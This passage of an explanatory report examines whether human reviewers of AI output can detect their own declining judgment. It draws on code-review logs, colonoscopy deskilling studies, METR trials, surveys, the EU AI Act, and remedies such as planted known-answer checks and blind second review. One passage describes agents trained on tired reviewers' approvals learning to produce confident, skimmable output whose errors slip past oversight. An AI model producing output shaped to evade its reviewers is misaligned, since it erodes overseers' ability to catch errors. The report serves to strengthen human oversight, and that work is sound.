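This table compares the two extremes. Between the first and second halves of people's reviews, approval rose less, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest didn't change.

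Yu and colleagues also collected reviews of human-written requests in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved human code more often than AI code (37.8% compared with 30.7%). By June, approval of human code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below approval of AI code. This comparison is by month and doesn't follow individual reviewers. The agents may also have taken over the easy changes and left people with the harder ones, which would lower approval of human code even if reviewers' standards stayed the same. Still, if reviewers had become generally tired or lenient, they should have approved more human code too, so the fall is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

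### Habituation or justified trust?

That leaves two main explanations. Reviewers may have grown used to AI code that seemed fine and stopped reading it closely, or they may have correctly learned that the agents wrote good code. Yu and colleagues lean toward the first explanation because comments became rarer as approvals rose. They reason that a reviewer whose growing trust was justified would approve more requests but still review each one as thoroughly as before.

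This reasoning isn't convincing. In Lijo's model of checking, a reviewer who correctly believes that the error rate has fallen *should* spend less time on each item. The number of comments mostly reflects how many problems the reviewer found, which depends on both how many there were and how closely the reviewer looked.

Comments would also become rarer just because approvals became more common, if approvals include fewer comments than other reviews. If approvals never included a comment on a specific line and other reviews averaged 1.4 throughout, the overall average would fall from 1.01 to 0.81, because the share of reviews that were not approvals fell from 72.1% to 57.6%. The actual figure at the end was 0.79, so the rise in approvals alone could account for nearly the whole drop. That is the extreme case, since people do sometimes comment on a request they approve. If approvals included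 half as many comments as other reviews, the rise in approvals would account for about 40% of the drop. This effect also weakens another of the paper's arguments, which is based on a correlation of −0.56 between the change in how often a reviewer approved and the change in how much they commented.

The researchers had no measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. All four agents they compared received updates in 2025. The typical request stayed about the same size, so the work had not become easier through smaller requests, but a change of the same size can contain fewer mistakes.

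Yu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each reviewer's record to separate the effect of experience from that of the date. Approval rose with the number of requests a person had reviewed but hardly at all with the date. If better code were the only cause of the rise, the date should have mattered more. However, the typical reviewer had written only 17 reviews, and each person's review count rises with the date, so the two effects are hard to separate.

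The time stamps don't help much either. The median time from when a request was submitted to when it was reviewed grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think that requests waited longer in a queue while reviewers spent less time reading them, but the records don't include reading time. If a reviewer opened a request after 13 hours, the records would look much the same whether they studied it for 20 minutes or approved it in ten seconds.

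The reviewers' behaviour clearly changed, but better code explains the change about as well as habituation does. Nobody asked the reviewers whether they had noticed it. Researchers could fairly easily ask the 52 people who had each written at least 50 reviews what share of the agents' requests they approved at first and what share they approve now, then compare the answers with the log. The comparison would show whether people know that their own behaviour has changed, though not whether the extra approvals were mistakes.

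### Doctors who found fewer growths without AI

Medical records come closer to measuring performance. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the colon that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. If the rate falls while the patients stay similar, the doctor is probably missing more adenomas.

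The fall in doctors' unaided detection mentioned earlier comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They used records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks suspected growths on the screen, and it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction and the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

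In examinations done without AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. This is a fall of six percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

The biggest problem with the study is that the centres became much busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says the workload could have lowered the detection rate by leaving doctors with less time or more fatigue. Osmani also doubts that doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill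 in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

The results with the AI switched on make the workload explanation more plausible. Doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of those examinations, which is also below the 28.4% from before the AI was introduced. If the doctors had lost only their *unaided* skill, one would expect the AI to make up for it. A busier schedule or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection both with and without the AI, but so could doctors becoming less attentive in general, including when the AI was helping them.

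The fall also varied widely between centres and was largest, at 12 points, in the centre with the highest initial rate. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean may explain the large falls at centres that started high. It is less likely to explain the overall fall, because the researchers included all four centres and detection fell in every one.

In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have shifted their attention. If the AI reliably detects growths, a doctor can concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the colon or on judging which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. In line with this view, the average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed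 per examination (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Advanced adenomas are so rare, however, that the study could easily have missed a real difference. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and a co-author described their work as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

### Later studies of unaided detection

Newer results are more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least five millimetres across, rather than counting adenomas.

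| | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did reliably better or worse at the end than at the beginning. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error runs from roughly a five-point fall to a two-point rise, so a modest decline is still possible.

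A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025), also found no decline in detection without AI over three years at a hospital that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study covered 53 endoscopists, according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve with practice over three years, which could hide some harm from the AI.

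These results don't necessarily contradict the Polish ones. When researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had probably got used to receiving help rather than lost skill, which is closer to habituation. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Most overseers of AI work with it all the time, so their situation is more like the Polish doctors'.

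### Could a doctor have noticed?

None of these studies reports whether the doctors sensed any change. *Doctors who used AI assistance in procedures became 20% worse* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Romańczyk's team had not expected the fall and so had collected no data on the reasons for it. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had thought there might be a small effect, but not one this large among such experienced doctors. They advise doctors to monitor their own detection rates with and without AI.

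This is sensible advice, but it would work too slowly for an individual. Doctors in the Polish study averaged about 42 unaided examinations in the first period and 34 in the second. With so few examinations, a doctor's rate could easily move by ten points even if their ability hadn't changed. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist who was not involved in the study, told GI & Hepatology News that chance alone might move a doctor's rate by 8% or more in a dataset this small.

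A doctor would need about 820 unaided examinations before a real fall in their rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, and another 820 after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At the pace of the first three months, each set would take about five years. In the Norwegian trial, the experienced doctor with the largest fall of the six went from 36.1% to 28.5%, with more than 200 examinations in each period. A gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in 13 for any one doctor, and more often for the largest fall among six.

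A doctor's results contain too little information to reveal a six-point decline, so failing to notice one wouldn't show poor self-knowledge. The same is true of an overseer who reviews a few dozen pieces of AI work a month and rarely learns which errors they missed. Both would have to notice a change in how they work. Romańczyk speculates that the doctors had become used to looking for the green box that the AI draws around a suspected growth. A doctor might notice that they are waiting for the box long before statistics could confirm a decline.

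### Surveys of exhausted AI users

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) study *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, by Julie Bedard and colleagues (*Harvard Business Review*, 2026), reports a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. The researchers asked AI users whether they had ever experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity, and 14% said yes, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

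That percentage counts only people who noticed their exhaustion. A company where 14 of 100 AI users become exhausted and all 14 realise it would report 14%. So would a company where 40 of 100 become exhausted but only 14 realise it. If the second company taught its staff to recognise exhaustion, its percentage would go up even if nobody was more tired than before.

To say yes, people also had to recognise that they were mentally tired, attribute it to AI and judge that it had exceeded their capacity. Someone who blamed a bad night's sleep would say no. And because the question was whether this had *ever* happened, a person with one bad afternoon counts the same as a person who is exhausted every week.

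People who said yes also reported making 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones, according to iHeart's *Study Warns Overusing AI Can Give Workers 'Brain Fry'* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why*, minor errors were easy to correct, and major ones had consequences for safety, outcomes or important decisions.

The survey covers only errors that people noticed, remembered and were willing to report, so the result is hard to interpret. Tired people may make more mistakes. But people who are hard on themselves might report more fatigue and more mistakes without being any worse at their jobs, and someone who discovers a serious mistake may conclude afterwards that they were exhausted. The true difference could also be larger than the survey suggests, since tired people may overlook more of their own errors.

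The survey does contain some good examples of people noticing their judgment decline. After a long time going back and forth with an AI to organise ideas, a finance director could no longer tell whether the result made sense. They stopped and came back to it the next day, which is what one would want an overseer to do. But this happened after an intense session, and in the sleep-loss experiments too, people's self-ratings were most informative when they were very tired. The director's account doesn't show whether they would have noticed a smaller decline an hour or two earlier.

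Oversight itself seemed tiring. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that people whose AI work required a lot of oversight described 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People also said they were more productive with up to three AI tools, but much less so with four or more. The survey didn't measure their productivity, so it can't show whether the fourth tool slowed them down or only made them feel overwhelmed.

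Most of the researchers are consultants, which matters somewhat. They coined the term "brain fry", and Bedard recommends that companies redesign jobs and train employees in planning and prioritising, which is work that consultancies sell. The team also included researchers from the University of California, Riverside. The commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to wait for someone else to repeat the survey, preferably with a test of performance.

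*AI reshapes jobs while increasing mental demands* (Malinga, 2026) reports on a later BCG survey of 11,749 office workers in 14 countries. The survey found that AI improved people's experience of work while making it more mentally demanding, which BCG calls the "joy paradox". A general question about how work is going would therefore not be enough, because an overseer who enjoys the job more than before could honestly say that it is going well while finding it harder to keep up with the checking.

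### Reported critical thinking

A 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, asked 319 knowledge workers about their critical thinking when using AI. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in themselves reported more. In the article on the endoscopists, Rogelberg summarises the survey as finding that AI weakens people's judgment skills.

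This kind of survey can't establish that, because nobody tested the respondents' judgment. People who trust an AI may check it less because it is reliable at the tasks they give it. People who pride themselves on their thinking may rate both their confidence and their critical thinking highly, whatever they do. In the coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not spend longer on the work or run more tests.

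Lee and colleagues' survey is still evidence that some people know they think less critically when they use AI. This fits the interviews in which AI users described lowering their scrutiny on purpose. But people who had stopped thinking critically without realising it would have reported no change, so the survey can't show how common they are.

### Developers who believed they were faster

In METR's trial, which ran from February to June 2025, sixteen experienced programmers worked on real tasks from their own open-source projects. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. The programmers overestimated how much AI helped by about 40 percentage points on average, which means they believed it had saved them about 20% of their time.

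The programmers got the direction of the change wrong. Their speed fell by roughly a fifth with AI, but they thought it had risen by about as much. If we treat the tasks without AI as an earlier test and the tasks with AI as a later one, their tracking would be about −1.

One possible explanation is that programmers did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so even those who timed their work could not know how long it would have taken the other way. To estimate that, they may have relied on how hard the work felt, and writing a prompt and waiting for an answer probably feels easier than writing the code. Similarly, overseers can see what they approved today but not what they would have caught a year ago on the same material.

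The programmers misjudged their speed, but they might have been entirely right about whether their code worked. Some of the extra time may even have gone into checking the AI's output carefully, in which case they were slower partly because they were good overseers. Quality could be easier to judge than speed, because failed tests give programmers some feedback. It could also be harder, because a clock can measure how long a task took, but there is no equally simple way to detect a silent defect. Still, the trial shows that experienced people, on projects they know well, can be wrong about whether AI is making them better or worse at something.

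The slowdown itself is out of date. METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including ten from the first. With AI, those ten took 18% less time to complete tasks (margin of error: 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 newcomers took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true savings were larger, and that programmers in early 2026 were probably gaining more from AI than a year earlier.

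A programmer who believed throughout 2025 that AI was saving them 20% of their time would have been badly wrong in the spring but might have been about right by the end of the year, only because the AI had improved. Conversely, an overseer whose confidence is accurate today could become overconfident if their judgment got worse and their confidence stayed the same.

METR considers its second study unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

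In February 2026, METR said it was changing the design. The options include shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks for everyone, and assigning each programmer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Research on overseers would face the same difficulty, because testing whether people have lost skill requires them to work unaided. Those who depend most on AI, whose skills may have faded most, are likely to be the least willing to do so.

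### What people say about their gains now

In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked, in three different ways, how much AI increased the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI. METR prefers to ask about value because people may use AI for many quick tasks that weren't worth doing before. AI companies have used similar surveys of their own staff when assessing the risks of new models.

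Looking back, respondents gave a median estimate that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of the trial that measured a slowdown. Many of them could be right, since they were mostly different people doing different kinds of work, and they were estimating value rather than speed. But if programmers like those in the trial still overestimate how much AI helped them then, another year of experience hasn't corrected the mistake.

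METR had no direct measure of whether the answers were true, but it looked closely at the seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. Two of them had public examples of their work, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample was also far from representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suggests that, because they know about the trial, they may have lowered their estimates toward the truth or lowered them too far, or that their work may benefit less from AI. METR leans slightly toward the first explanation.

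If that is right, knowing about a common bias can improve people's answers without their observing anything new about their own work, because they may just subtract something for a bias they have read about. This would help an employer estimate how much AI is helping on average, but it wouldn't help an overseer notice a decline, because subtracting the same amount from a self-rating every month leaves the change between months the same.

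## How much weight an overseer's stated confidence can bear

Lawmakers, employers and AI companies already rely on people to judge their own work with AI. These self-assessments can still be useful, but the evidence on self-knowledge limits what anyone can safely do with them.

### Awareness of automation bias in the EU's AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide asylum claims or university admissions. Under the article, companies that provide these systems must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, to override or stop it, and "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output.

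The duty doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include education, asylum and criminal proceedings. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is 2 August 2028.

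An overseer can know that people tend to over-rely on AI without noticing when they are doing it themselves. They could explain automation bias correctly in a training course and approve a faulty result an hour later. The 2010 review of automation experiments found that training and instructions don't prevent the bias. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to test whether an overseer has it.

The article also names only one way judgment can fail, automation bias. This overlaps with habituation, but the text doesn't mention tiredness, lost skill or shifting standards. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) quotes an earlier European Parliament opinion warning that people who trust AI over their own judgment miss chances to refine their skills. The final Act leaves this warning out.

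Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that anyone can enforce the duty. It falls on the company that provides the system, but the employer controls other causes of the bias, such as workload and training. One bad decision doesn't prove that an overseer was biased, and for many decisions nobody knows what the right answer would have been. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as an instruction to display a notice, and argue that the article should instead require measures that make over-reliance less likely. Warnings can also make overseers so distrustful of an AI system that they reject good output.

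The Act relies less on any single person when an organisation uses remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the organisation acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

### Sign-offs and staff surveys

An approval is also a kind of self-report. It records that the reviewer was confident enough to let the work through, but not how confident they were or what they checked.

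Approvals can also influence the AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which a company trains an agent on its users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next version's errors would then be harder to catch, partly because reviewers had not noticed their own decline.

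AI companies have also used self-reports to estimate how much their models speed up AI research. Anthropic's safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration as a threshold, and the company looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. Some of the evidence comes from staff surveys described in system cards, the reports companies publish about new models. METR notes that the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 used surveys of fewer than 20 people, and that the card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, used a Slack poll of 130. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned what the fourfold productivity gain in that card meant and how far Anthropic as an institution believed it.

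Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives no survey figure in its assessment of automated AI research. To decide whether the model could replace researchers, Anthropic still relied most on its staff's experience of using it every day, and to them it did not seem close. Anthropic also ran CoBench, in effect a set of known-answer checks for the AI, in which the model has to find the causes of problems that the company's engineers have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. The company also tracks the overall pace of its research, but has kept many of those measures out of its public reports.

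Version 5.2 of both models followed in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects strongly to how the new system card handles the risk from automated AI research.

Knowing which way people usually err helps in weighing such reports. METR says that surveys have tended to find larger productivity gains than experiments. If employees generally overestimate how much AI helps them, a survey that finds a small gain is fairly good evidence that the gain is small. A survey that finds a fourfold gain is much harder to interpret, because the true figure could be far lower. Similarly, employees who overlook some of a model's silent defects will think it is better than it is. So if they say it can't replace them, that is more believable than if they said it could, unless they just don't want to think of themselves as replaceable.

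METR recommends that AI companies survey managers or people who study productivity rather than ask individual employees about themselves. It also wants to survey the same people repeatedly and compare their predictions with their later reports. That would test whether people's answers are consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

### What a confidence report is worth

Suppose a team of reviewers has approved 1,000 pieces of AI-written work, and 20% of those approvals are wrong. The reviewers marked each approval as high or low confidence. They expressed low confidence in 35% of the wrong approvals and 20% of the right ones.

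| | Wrong approvals | Right approvals | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 70 | 160 | 230 | 30% |
| High confidence | 130 | 640 | 770 | 17% |
| All | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

These reviewers are about as good at judging themselves as the people in the experiments with AI. To compare them, assume that confidence follows a bell curve for wrong approvals and another of the same width for right ones, and that reviewers say "low" whenever their confidence is below some fixed point. The two curves are then d = 0.46 standard deviations apart. Li and Steyvers give the formula for turning this distance into an AUC:

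AUC = Φ(d / √2) = 0.63,

where Φ again converts a position on the bell curve into a proportion. The experiments with law-school questions found AUCs between 0.56 and 0.62. Asking only for "high" or "low" also wastes some of what reviewers know. The two-level answers in the table have an AUC of just 0.575, so a finer scale would be better.

Overseers' confidence reports are useful for deciding what to check again. If a second reader has time for 230 items and finds every error in them, checking the low-confidence items will turn up 70 errors, about 50% more than the roughly 46 expected from 230 items chosen at random.

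However, the reports don't justify leaving high-confidence approvals unchecked. One in six of those approvals is wrong, and together they contain nearly two thirds of the errors. To reduce the one in six to one in a hundred, while still marking 20% of right approvals as low confidence, reviewers would have to express low confidence in 97% of their wrong approvals. By the formula above, this requires an AUC of about 0.97, far higher than any in the experiments with AI.

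If only 2% of all approvals were wrong, the same reviewers would be wrong in 1.6% of their high-confidence approvals and 3.4% of their low-confidence ones. A low-confidence approval would then be far safer than a high-confidence one in the first case. An employer therefore can't tell how much to rely on a reviewer's confidence without knowing how often the reviewer is wrong overall, and the reviewer's confidence doesn't provide that.

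Confidence reports are even less useful for detecting decline. Suppose the 1,000 approvals came from 1,800 submissions, of which 1,000 were faulty, and the reviewers rejected no sound work. They caught 80% of the faulty submissions. If their catch rate falls to 60% on similar work, they will approve 1,200 submissions, and a third of those approvals will be wrong. But if they express low confidence in correct and wrong approvals at the same rates as before, the share of low-confidence approvals will rise only from 23% to 25%. An employer would need about 7,200 approvals from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. If the reviewers are also becoming more trusting, the share may not rise at all.

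### Fitness declarations in aviation

Part 117 of the US aviation regulations, which covers passenger airlines, relies only partly on pilots' own judgment of their fitness. Pilots must state before a flight that they are fit for duty, and if a pilot reports being too tired, the airline may not let them continue. But even pilots who feel fine must have ten hours of rest before they report for duty, and in a crew of two they may fly only eight or nine hours, depending on when they start.

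Saying they are tired is thus enough to keep pilots off a flight, but the limits on hours still apply to pilots who say they are fit. The driving-simulator experiment gives a good reason for this difference, because an airline that relied on declarations alone could easily miss the pilots most affected by lost sleep. Pilots may also feel pressure to say they are fit when a full aircraft is waiting.

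An employer could copy this arrangement for people who review AI output by limiting the length of review sessions and letting reviewers stop early. But rest doesn't restore lost skill, so airlines separately test pilots at regular intervals, often in simulators.

### Known-answer checks and their cost

Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing reviewers with known-answer checks, which they call canaries. The employer plants known errors in an agent's output and responds to missed ones with a break, a change of task or retraining. These checks measure whether the reviewer catches errors, so they work even if the reviewer is unaware of any decline.

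Their main drawback is the number of items they need. Let p₁ be a reviewer's true catch rate in the first period, p₂ the rate in the second, and p̄ the average of the two. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of faulty items needed in each period is roughly

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

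Detecting a fall from 80% to 60% this way takes 82 planted items in each period, far fewer than the 7,200 approvals it would take to detect the same decline from confidence reports. A reviewer who handles 40 items a day, one in 20 of them planted, would still need about two months to get through 82. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the number rises to 294, which would take more than half a year.

An employer can reduce the testing each reviewer needs. If a long record shows that a reviewer catches 80% of planted errors, about 36 new items are enough to detect a fall to 60%. An employer can also pool results across reviewers. Ten reviewers would get through 82 items in about four days, which would show whether the team as a whole had declined but not which reviewers had.

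The planted errors also have to be realistic. If they are cruder than an agent's real errors, reviewers will look better than they are and may learn to recognise the planted ones. The employer has to include sound items as well, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Someone must also make sure that no planted error ends up in the finished product.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results to judge reviewers as well as to support them. They also warn of Goodhart's law, which says that measures tend to become less reliable once people have a reason to score well on them. A reviewer whose pay depends on catching planted errors might look for those errors and read everything else less carefully.

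Other signals are easier to collect but more ambiguous. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviewers who spend less time on each item while approving just as many, who disagree with the agent less often, or who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. In Lijo's model of checking, though, a reviewer should spend less time on work that has become more reliable. These signals are a good reason to give a reviewer known-answer checks, but they can't replace those checks.

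### A second reviewer who doesn't know the first verdict

An employer can also have two people review the same work independently. If each misses 20% of the faults and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. If they tend to miss the same faults, the share missed by both will be between 4% and 20%. The second reviewer should not know what the first decided, because they may look less closely at work that has already been approved.

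Blind second review can measure a reviewer's catch rate without planted errors. Suppose reviewer A checks some work, and reviewer B then checks it without seeing A's findings. B finds 15 faults, 12 of which A also found. If B's finds are a fair sample of all the faults, A's catch rate is about 12 out of 15, or 80%. Repeating this a few months later would show whether A had got worse.

This method overestimates A's catch rate if both reviewers miss the same subtle faults, because those faults never enter the calculation. The overestimate matters less for detecting a change in A's catch rate, as long as B keeps finding the same kinds of fault. A bigger problem is that two people who work with the same AI may come to overlook the same things. If B's standards shift along with A's, their agreement will look like evidence that both are doing well. Somebody who rarely uses the AI would be a better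 choice for B.

The method also takes a lot of work, because the second reviewer has to find about 82 faults in each period to detect a fall from 80% to 60% with the same certainty as before. Half of the programmers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed already required a second reviewer for high-risk changes, so some employers could get part of this information by hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer and recording both verdicts.

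### Writing down a judgment before seeing the AI's

Mitchell and colleagues also propose that overseers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. This also leaves a record of the overseer's unaided judgment. If a doctor writes down each diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and someone later establishes the correct one, reviewers can calculate the doctor's own accuracy for each month they have worked with the AI.

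This is easiest when the decision is short, such as a diagnosis or a risk score. Writing a whole program before reading the agent's version would give up most of the benefit of having an agent. A programmer could still first list what the program must handle and how they would test it. That might help with the most common failure in the coding-agent experiment, in which people never ran a test that could have exposed the defect, but the experiment didn't try it.

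People may not like such measures. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems that don't try to curb their over-reliance. An overseer who has to write down a view for every item may soon start writing the first thing that comes to mind, and the record would then understate their skill.

### Breaks, rotation and unaided practice

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, and having them regularly do the work without AI. They point out that breaks and rotation still work after an overseer's judgment has declined, because nobody has to notice the decline first. Their article is a position paper that doesn't test these remedies, so the case for them depends on other research.

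The evidence is strongest for breaks and limits on hours, since decades of experiments show that tired people perform worse. But the small driving experiment by Biggs and colleagues suggested that a short break may restore confidence faster than it restores performance.

Evidence on alternating between assisted and unassisted work is less encouraging. The Polish endoscopists had AI on some days and not on others, and their unaided detection rate still fell, though their busier schedule may explain the drop. The Norwegian doctors, whose rates did not reliably change, had stopped using AI altogether. Perhaps people need longer stretches of unaided work than occasional days, but neither study was designed to test this.

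Whether or not unaided practice preserves skill, it also gives overseers a chance to notice that a task has become harder for them. But the Turkish students overestimated how well they had done right after taking their exam without AI, so someone should score the practice and tell the overseer the result.

### Feedback and calibration training

Employers might instead try to make overseers better at judging themselves, most obviously by telling them when they were right and wrong. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who received feedback and a reward for correct answers rejected far more of the chatbot's wrong answers. Overseers don't automatically get feedback on silent defects, but employers can provide it through known-answer checks and second reviews.

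Feedback may improve people's judgment without improving their calibration. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) cites earlier research in which telling people the outcome after each judgment did not make them better calibrated. This seems to conflict with the experiment on AI-written texts, in which people who got feedback were far more often right when they felt most certain. The feedback may have taught them to recognise AI-written text, which would make their confident answers more accurate even if they were no better at judging their own accuracy.

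Training that improves calibration usually combines expert instruction with personal feedback, and often takes several sessions. The November experiment tested a simpler method: letting people watch an AI express uncertainty. The researchers asked 300 novices to judge how likely it was that a white blood cell in a picture was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. Participants first judged 100 cells and learned the true answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI system's prediction after each. In the last part, they worked without feedback or AI.

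The AI was right about 94% of the time, and the researchers randomly varied how it expressed its predictions. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious. Another group saw corrected probabilities, which matched the system's accuracy and were therefore often close to 0% or 100%. A third group saw only the predicted label, "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group that saw the overly cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its average calibration error, measured with Fleming and Lau's formula C, fell from 0.063 to about 0.041, while the other groups' errors barely changed. Participants were far too certain at first, and nearly half of their answers were at or below 10% or at or above 90%. The cautious AI, unlike the well-calibrated one, showed them a level of uncertainty that suited their own skill.

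This is a real improvement, but an employer of overseers most needs to know which of their judgments to doubt. People who saw the cautious display were not reliably better than the other groups at telling blasts from other cells. They had mostly become less certain about everything, without learning which cells deserved more doubt. If the reviewers in the earlier example lowered all their ratings by ten points, the same approvals would still be at the bottom of the list, and a second reader who started there would find no more errors than before.

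A general reduction in confidence is also right for only one level of skill. Someone who learns to say "70%" when they are right 70% of the time will be overconfident again if their accuracy falls to 60%, unless they notice the fall. The experiment lasted a single session, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasts or whether people would adjust again if their accuracy changed. Its participants were novices, while many overseers are experienced.

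The result does suggest caution about how AI systems display confidence. As in the experiment by Li and colleagues, an overseer's confidence might drift toward that of a system that is nearly always certain. The researchers say companies should not try to prevent this by secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty. They recommend keeping the accurate probability available and openly labelling any version designed for teaching.

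Mitchell and colleagues also propose training people to recognise when their attention is fading. If such training works, it should help more with tiredness than with lost skill or shifting standards, which are probably harder to notice.

### Why it is still worth asking

Asking overseers about their own judgment is quicker than any of these alternatives. It takes a few seconds, while a set of known-answer checks may take months. METR defends surveys as a cheap but flawed complement to other evidence, and the same is true of these questions. When an overseer starts working with a new system, or does work that nobody else is qualified to check, their own opinion may be the only information available. The finance director in the BCG survey stopped work after no longer being able to tell whether a result made sense, and no known-answer check would have provided that warning in time.

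Overseers' answers about their own judgment don't all deserve the same weight. Suppose an overseer's judgment is seriously impaired in 100 of 1,000 work sessions, and that the overseer reports being too tired to judge well in 30 of those 100 sessions and in 27 of the other 900.

| | Impaired sessions | Other sessions | Chance of impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer reports being too tired | 30 | 27 | 53% |
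| Overseer reports nothing | 70 | 873 | 7% |

The chance of impairment was 10% before anyone asked. An admission raises it to 53%, while silence lowers it only to 7%. An employer should therefore act on an admission but take almost no reassurance from silence. This holds whenever people with a problem are much more likely to admit to one than people without, but still usually don't.

Some overseers' admissions that their judgment has declined will be false alarms, as the emergency doctors' sleepiness at night seems to have been. But postponing a review or asking someone else to do it usually does much less harm than approving a serious error. This is less true when a delay is itself dangerous, as it would be for a patient with a blocked artery.

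People will only admit to a problem if it is safe. If overseers lose pay or standing for saying they are tired, they will soon stop saying it, and their employer won't be able to tell whether an overseer who says nothing is tired or well. An employer who also uses known-answer checks has to be careful for the same reason. An overseer who reports being tired and is then disciplined for missing a planted error that afternoon is unlikely to report it again.
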